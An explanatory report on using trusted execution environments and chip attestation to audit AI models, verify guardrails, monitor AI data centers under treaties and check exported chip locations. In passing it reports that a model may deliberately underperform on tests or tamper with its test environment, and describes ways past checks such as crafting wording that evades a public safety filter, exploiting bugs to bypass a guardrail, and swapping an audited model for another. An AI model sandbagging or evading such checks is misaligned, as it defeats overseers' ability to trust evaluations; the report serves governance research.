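The University of Cambridge researchers built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust Amazon. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and compressed its weights to 4 bits each to save memory. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (conversations that may provoke harmful replies).

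| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | Same number of cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

By these figures, the enclave cost 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the gap arose because Nitro Enclaves could not use a GPU, so the language model had to run without one. The enclave reduced the speed by only 10%, though it required a machine that cost twice as much. Confidential GPUs have since removed most of the extra cost.

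With a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. Schnabl and colleagues say such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than their own method, but they did not measure the difference. Older figures support their claim. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. *DiFR* (2025) cites another system that needed about 2,646 seconds for every token.

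These figures are already out of date. *Sable* (2026) reports 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds per parameter and token on a 32-billion-parameter model, 40 to 64 times less than zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU. If the cost scales with size, a model like the one in the Cambridge prototype would need

$$8 \times 10^9 \times (0.48 \text{ to } 0.75)\ \text{ps} \approx 4 \text{ to } 6\ \text{ms per token}$$

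The enclave took about 540 milliseconds just to generate a token. Sable's proofs do not yet hide the weights, but the paper puts FlashProve, a rival system which does hide them, in the same range.

Speed is therefore no longer a convincing reason to prefer a TEE, and mutual secrecy is a better one. A zero-knowledge proof hides the model's weights from the evaluator, but the developer sees the test questions because it has to run the model on them to produce the proof. Hiding the questions as well would require adding much slower methods of computing on encrypted data.

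### Linking the audited model to the deployed one

A developer could pass an audit with a cautious model and then sell access to a different one. The signed result would remain valid because it applies only to the weights loaded for the test. Customers can't reliably detect the switch by questioning the model. *CertClaim* (2026) found that existing methods either flag honest providers who have made permitted changes or fail to detect substitutes derived from the claimed model. A dishonest provider might also make the switch in only a fraction of sessions.

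Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the deployed model in a TEE too. The TEE fetches the audit statement from the log, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the hashes differ. For each prompt $p$ and reply $x$, it signs

$$A_{\text{reply}} = \mathrm{Sign}\big(H(M),\, p,\, x,\, R\big)$$

The user's software can check that the reply came from the model whose evaluation gave the result $R$. *KNOX* (2026) adds the GPU's attestation report to a similar statement, so the evidence covers both chips.

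Cryptographic proofs can also provide this link. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that publishes a commitment to its model during the audit. A commitment is a short value that reveals nothing about the model but matches no other model. The company then proves to each customer that the answer they received came from the committed model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) applies this idea to commercial language models. The company sees the customer's question, but this doesn't matter here because it would normally see the question anyway.

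Matching weights are not enough, because a company can change a model's behavior without touching them. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that attestation also cover the serving code, the output filters, the rules for choosing each word, and any adjustments to the model's internal activity, with a signed log of every change. The Cambridge system lets a developer audit a compressed model and deploy the full one, assuming they behave alike. But the compressed version scored 7.5 points lower on MMLU, partly because it also had a smaller context, so its safety results may not carry over to the full model.

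A user's later complaint about a harmful reply is also hard to verify. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so an investigator who runs the same model on the same prompt may get a different reply, as *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) points out. The investigator has to rely on the chip's signature instead.

The published account of the Gemini trial describes no such link to the service that Google's customers use. Google chose the weights that went into the TEE, and the evaluators could not see them. The leading providers' standard services had no documented TEE protection in May 2026, so there was nothing to link an audit statement to. Ansari also judges that tools for governing deployed models are ready only where the company running the model cooperates, and that none is adequate against a capable state.

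### Proof-of-Guardrail

A developer can show that a safety filter checked each reply, instead of auditing a model in advance. Jin, Duan and colleagues built such a system for AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks) in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026). A small open-source program in a TEE contains the filter, or guardrail, and all the agent's inputs and outputs pass through it. The developer loads the agent afterward, so its instructions stay private. For each reply, the TEE signs the program's measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the reply.

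In tests on Nitro Enclaves, users could detect every attempt to alter the filter's code, the attestation or the reply. Responses took 34% longer on average. The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a basic one that could run the agent without protection.

Jin and colleagues warn against presenting this as a proof of safety. One of their filters, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content in their test, and 41% of its warnings were false alarms. Because the filter has to be public, a malicious developer can study it and find wording that gets past it. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached. The agent might also exploit a bug in the surrounding program to run commands inside the TEE and bypass the filter. To prevent this, Jin and colleagues suggest restricting developers to text instructions. In their prototype, the filter's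 model ran on an outside company's servers, so the attestation showed that the program had sent the text there but not which model had judged it.

### Whether the test was any good

Audits have the same weakness as guardrails, because a TEE will sign the result of a test whether the test is trivial or thorough. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a similar limit in grant evaluation, where attestation can certify that the right model processed the right input, but not that it made a good decision.

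Good tests are hard to write. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results apply much beyond the setting of the test. A model may also deliberately underperform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that treaty inspectors might verify that a model scores below an agreed limit on a risk test, but somebody still has to show that staying below the limit makes the world safer.

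Ordinary attestation measures software only as it loads, so an evaluator would need separate software to watch for a model tampering with its environment during the test. Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that if a model tried this, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt, but a measurement taken at load time wouldn't detect the attempt.

Flaws in a test are harder to notice when the test is secret. Researchers can read a public benchmark and point out ambiguous questions or wrong answers, but MLCommons did not share its reserved prompts widely even within its own working groups. An evaluator can reduce this problem by letting a few independent experts review the questions first and by publishing the questions after retiring them.

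## Verifying what an AI data center runs

A TEE can protect a secret test of one AI model, but the result covers only that model. The developer could be training a more dangerous one in the same building. Some proposals for governing AI therefore use attestation to check everything a data center runs.

Suppose two rival states agree not to train any model with more than a fixed number of operations. Each wants evidence that the other is complying, but neither will let foreign inspectors see its model weights, its users' prompts or its military work. Attestation seems well suited to this problem because a chip can identify its software without revealing the data.

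AI verification is usually compared with nuclear agreements, under which states declare their facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and its inspectors check the declarations. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) applies this approach to AI chips. She wrote the paper on a fellowship at MIRI, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. She expects AI to be harder to verify, because a dangerous model may not require rare, detectable materials, and anyone can copy it or send it across a border.

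### Workload declarations

Suppose a facility with 10,000 chips declares that it uses them only to answer requests with approved models. A program in each confidential virtual machine (CVM) records every batch of work:

$$\text{declaration} = \big(\text{time},\ \text{server},\ H(M),\ H(X),\ H(Y),\ c\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $X$ the input, $Y$ the output, $H$ a hash function and $c$ the number of operations. The hashes commit the facility to particular data without revealing them. Short prompts need a secret random value mixed in, because an inspector could otherwise guess a prompt and compare the hashes. The program adds each record to a transparency log, and the chips attest that the approved version of the program is running.

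The same program can enforce rules by passing every request through a safety filter, sending suspicious ones to a second private model for a decision, and checking that users have permission without identifying them. Inspectors examine the program without reading any conversations.

Gloria Z divides the inspectors' task into three parts:

- **Accuracy:** the declared work took place as described. A facility violates this if it declares a batch it never ran or names the wrong model.
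- **Compliance:** the declared work follows the agreed rules, such as a limit on training or a mandatory safety filter.
- **Completeness:** the facility declared all of its work.

Attestation helps with accuracy and compliance if the program is sound and the measurement covers everything that affects its behavior. WhatsApp's auditors found that a measurement can easily miss an important setting. Model hashes can fail similarly. If the program hashes the weights too early in the loading process, or the agreement doesn't specify the order of the weights, a facility could build two models that behave differently but have the same hash, without breaking the hash function.

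### Why completeness is the hardest part

An attestation report covers only one CVM. On the same machine, the hypervisor can start a second CVM that trains a forbidden model and keeps no log. The monitored CVM cannot detect the second one because TEEs isolate guests from each other. This isolation protects customers' data, such as a hospital's X-rays, but it also hides the second CVM from inspectors.

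Even a small undeclared share matters. If each of the 10,000 chips performs $10^{15}$ operations per second, the facility performs $10^{19}$, and 1% of that is $10^{17}$. MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict threshold of $10^{24}$ operations, which the hidden 1% reaches in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{10^{17}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

Gloria Z rounds this to 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The estimate assumes the chips run at full speed. At 40% of full speed, a more realistic rate for training, the hidden run would take about 290 days.

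More generally, $N$ chips that each perform $r$ operations per second can reach a limit $L$ within a time $T$ if the undeclared share is at least

$$f = \frac{L}{N\,r\,T}$$

Over a year, $f$ is about 0.3% for 10,000 chips and 0.03% for 100,000, so inspectors need to be more precise in larger facilities. A higher limit makes their work easier. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses systemic risk, and the hidden 1% would need more than three years to reach that threshold. But a high limit also permits more capable models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* points out that developers can also improve a modestly trained model's answers by letting it compute longer for each one, which no training limit covers.

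Existing rules rely on developers' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an earlier survey of 20 possible mechanisms, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to verify those figures.

An operator with 10,000 chips can hide 1% of its work by not declaring 100 of them or by using every chip for undeclared work for 14 minutes a day. Inspectors could require a report from each registered chip, which would expose missing chips. But a chip can still do forbidden work between reports, and a secret data center would send no reports.

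### Meters, challenges and recomputation

Power meters provide evidence that doesn't depend on what the chips report. Ten thousand H100s draw up to 7 megawatts, and the hidden 1% accounts for 70 kilowatts of that. A meter can easily register a difference that size, but the inspectors must also know, to within 1%, how much power the declared work should have used. According to Ansari, classifiers that combine power use, network traffic and chip activity have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy. Those results came from clouds whose operators were not trying to evade detection, and no published study gives false alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

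Network traffic can also reveal undeclared training. Servers that train a model together usually exchange large amounts of data, a different traffic pattern from that of servers answering requests. This evidence may weaken because newer training methods need much less communication. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

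Performance counters inside the chips would give more detail, and the H100 already has them. But these counters reveal so much about a running program that researchers have used similar ones on AMD processors to recover secrets from protected virtual machines. Nvidia therefore disables its counters in confidential mode, so inspectors who want precise metering would have to accept a possible leak or find a way to release only coarse totals.

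Inspectors can also send random challenges, such as asking a chip to do a quick calculation with the weights of the model the operator says it is running. A B200 can read its 180 gigabytes of memory in a few hundredths of a second. Refilling that memory from the host would take about 3.5 seconds at the ordinary transfer speed that Asad and Grunseid measured, so a chip that has loaded a different model would miss a tight deadline. However, a neighboring GPU could supply the weights faster, and a correct answer doesn't rule out a smaller hidden job in the remaining memory.

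The operator's best way to conceal hidden work is to exaggerate the declared work. If a facility claims that its chips were busy all day with approved requests, the power bill looks normal and no time seems to be missing. Recomputation targets this. Inspectors choose declarations at random, obtain the committed data and run the work again in a protected environment. If 1% of declarations are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 300 reruns will find at least one with a probability of

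$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 95\%$$

GPUs can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so inspectors need either software that removes the variation or a tolerance for small differences, which cheats might exploit. A facility could also compute an answer once and declare it twice, and reruns would confirm both declarations. Baker and colleagues propose ways to handle both problems.

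Together, these checks would force an operator to keep a false account consistent across the power meter, the network, the chips' memory and the reruns. That is much harder than evading a single check, but nobody has shown that the combination can find a missing 1% in a working data center. Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems without a settled design.

### When a state owns the machines

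Commercial confidential computing assumes that the operator wants to stay in business. A state that has decided to break a treaty is a different opponent:

| | Cloud customer | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Likely attacker | Rogue employee or intruder | The state that owns or controls the machines |
| Physical access | Brief, with a risk of discovery | Unlimited, and possibly before installation |
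| Main danger | Someone reads the data | Someone forges reports or hides work |
| Chip maker | Usually independent of the attacker | May have to obey the attacker's government |
| Machine stops reporting | Customer loses a service | Inspector loses sight of the chips |

Much of the industry's software would also work for verifying what an AI data center runs. Reproducible builds, measured boot and transparency logs work the same way whoever does the checking. The Gemini evaluations showed that two organizations can run a test without exchanging their secrets, and the audits of WhatsApp identified mistakes to avoid.

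The assumptions about hardware do not hold when the data center's owner is a state under inspection. TEE.fail and DDRop both forged attestation reports with cheap equipment, which a state could use on every server it owns. Cloud providers can reassure customers by listing the chips in their guarded buildings, but here the guards would work for the state being inspected. A government that controlled a chip maker's certification key could forge reports without opening a server. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so China would have little reason to rely on their signatures from data centers in the United States.

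The operator can also switch off the monitored program, which confidential computing is not designed to prevent. A treaty's rules can address this. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI agreement could treat an unexplained gap in monitoring the same way.

In his hardware survey, Ansari argues that treaties need hardware that shows evidence of tampering, not hardware that nobody can tamper with. IAEA inspections work similarly, using seals and visits to make cheating risky. Current servers don't meet even this easier standard, because some interposer attacks leave no trace, so inspectors would have to add their own seals, cameras or sensors.

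Ansari's later survey rates 15 of 20 ways to govern deployed models as available, but "available" means only that companies already use the underlying technology.

### Commercial demand and open hardware

Gloria Z accepts most of these objections but remains optimistic. Apple, Meta and others are already paying to prove that they cannot read users' data. This requires software that outsiders can inspect and chips that reliably report what software they are running. Treaty inspectors need both as well. It should be easier to add requirements to a product that companies want to sell than to impose a separate inspection system on them.

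Apple's arrangement with Google supports Gloria Z's argument, since it includes an open-source host stack and two independent roots of trust that no government had to order. Memory encryption is a counterexample, because Intel and AMD still treat interposer attacks as out of scope. She concedes that a company gains little by protecting an ordinary product against the most powerful adversaries. Commercial demand will probably supply most of the software for treaty verification, but governments may have to pay for the stronger hardware.

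She considers trust in chip makers the hardest problem and proposes open hardware as the remedy. OpenTitan and Caliptra are published designs for the small component that holds a chip's keys and checks its firmware. Some Chromebooks already contain such designs. Rival states could examine a published design, much as they already examine and use the same cryptographic algorithms.

Publishing a chip's design does not prove that the factory followed it. Inspectors could take random chips apart, scan their circuits and compare them with the design, but Baker and colleagues list a reliable method for this comparison as an open research problem. The maker also creates or certifies the chips' keys today. A physically unclonable function could instead derive a key from tiny random differences between chips, so that the maker never has a copy. Someone would still have to record which keys belong to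 genuine chips. The parties to a treaty could do this together at the factory.

Alternatively, a law could require chip makers to show confidential designs to outside experts. This would be quicker than waiting for open designs to reach leading AI chips. But everyone else would have to trust the experts, so this approach would suit a single country's regulator better than a treaty between rivals.

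### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues avoid making a treaty depend on TEEs. Their plan, based on published research and 18 expert interviews, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. It has six layers, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips record traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
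| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare traffic between chips with the declarations | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and secured chips rerun samples | Unsolved technical problems; needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
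| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

TEEs belong mainly to the first layer. Inspectors can attach taps and sensors to existing chips, including ones they do not trust. Reruns take place on a small cluster that both sides guard, which is far easier to secure than 10,000 chips in the inspected party's building.

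Chips, taps and sensors only work if inspectors know where the data center is. Informants and intelligence agencies may be the best chance of finding a secret one. They also require little new technology, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research has advanced considerably. A treaty signed in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on people, such as informants and intelligence officers.

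### Purpose-built governance hardware

Some researchers want to design chips for verification from the start. The best-known proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It places a second processor beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure. This processor monitors all instructions and data entering or leaving the chip. It can count operations, sign records of training and block work that breaks an agreed rule. If someone opens the enclosure, the system erases its secrets and can disable the chip permanently.

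Unlike ordinary attestation, this addresses completeness directly, because the second processor monitors everything the AI chip does. A second CVM would use the same chip, so it would appear in the same count. However, one small processor would become the most valuable target in the building. Nobody has published how much this monitoring would slow the AI chip down.

Another design spreads the control over the chip itself. Petrie, whose work Ansari summarizes, proposes thousands of tiny security blocks that each hold an allowance of computation and shut down part of the chip when it runs out. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most

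$$\frac{10^4 \times 4 \times 10^4}{8 \times 10^{10}} = 0.5\%$$

of the transistors on an H100. To renew the allowance, an authority issues a signed license. In a related scheme, a chip without a valid license falls back to 1% of its normal speed. That may still be too much for a treaty, because 10,000 throttled chips could together perform the $10^{17}$ operations per second of the earlier example.

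None of this hardware is ready. Ansari reports that on-chip metering has no working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. Building in such controls is feasible because a few companies now make nearly all advanced AI chips, but production may be less concentrated by the time the hardware arrives.

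The survey also rates TEEs as needing more research before regulators can use them, partly because Nvidia's confidential mode supported only one GPU at a time. It now supports more than one, but the largest training runs use thousands of chips across many racks, so the objection still partly applies.

### Checking where exported chips are

Attestation already has one regulatory use, checking a chip's location, that doesn't require knowing what the chip is running. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers route them through other countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites one network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in eight months. Officials would like to check, for example, that a chip sold to a Malaysian company is still in Malaysia.

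IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study by a think tank, favors measuring delay. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a trusted "landmark" server sends a challenge to the chip, which answers with a signature that proves its identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the answer takes a time $t$, the chip is no farther away than

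$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the answer after 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometers. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, because the answer would take at least 30 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

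Researchers have demonstrated the method with H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen landmark servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Georgetown research center CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify which country a chip is in, but too coarse to distinguish neighboring data centers.

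The method depends on the signing key. A smuggler who extracted it could leave the key on a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by its distinctive physical characteristics rather than a key. They recognized chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

Nvidia introduced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. It was optional at first, and PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reported that its location estimates, based on network delay, were about as accurate as those from looking up an internet address. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government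 audits, and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News pointed out that Nvidia gave no starting date and no penalty for refusing.

Fleet Intelligence checks a chip's identity and firmware daily or on request, and Nvidia's own service evaluates the evidence. The check doesn't attest which program ran. According to Nvidia's documentation, attestation also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The smuggling network that Gomes describes dealt in H100s and H200s, which Fleet Intelligence monitors but does not attest.

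Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require it for exported advanced chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the idea "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its November announcement makes his account more believable.

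Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the act in the annual defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, but as of December 4 it had not yet passed this one.

The Chip Security Act may not lead to attestation. Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, quotes the March version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. That version gives the department a year to act and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspection. Rehman objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can move its chips before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors already use surprise visits for the same reason.

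Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip, since a Chinese developer can rent computing power from a data center in Malaysia without moving any hardware. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate interim rule that the Commerce Department issued on November 16 to address this.

### Control over users

These proposals revive the old dispute over trusted computing, because a treaty would depend on chips that report on their owners. Some critics oppose relying on TEEs for any public purpose, because companies have long used them against their customers. Others fear that a government would start with a privacy-preserving monitor and later demand an intrusive one.

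Gloria Z shares the fear of mass surveillance, but thinks attestation could help prevent it. Inspectors would check how a program handles data without reading the data, and citizens could use the same method to check that their government is not misusing AI to spy on them. This protection would fail if whoever approves the program later approved a more intrusive version, which a public log would reveal but not prevent.

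Remote shutdown causes the most alarm. Nvidia has campaigned against "kill switches", and the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, replies that the act "explicitly forbids" them. But under the passage it quotes, the act only can't be interpreted as requiring a kill switch, so a manufacturer could still add one. For treaties, researchers have proposed requiring several governments to agree before anyone can disable a chip. That would reduce the risk of abuse by one state, but many states would still refuse to buy hardware that foreigners could turn off.

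More complete verification sharpens this conflict. If every AI chip ran only approved software, as iPhones run only approved apps, inspectors would hardly need to count operations, but whoever approved the software would control all AI computing. Baker and colleagues limit inspectors' power by exempting smaller projects, so most people and companies would never come under their system.

That restraint means small-scale misuse goes unnoticed. Gomes hopes that attested hardware under a body like the IAEA would let developers keep publishing model weights safely, although he acknowledges problems with older chips and civil liberties. His own evidence suggests that such hardware would only partly achieve this. He cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20, and many published models now run on an ordinary home computer.
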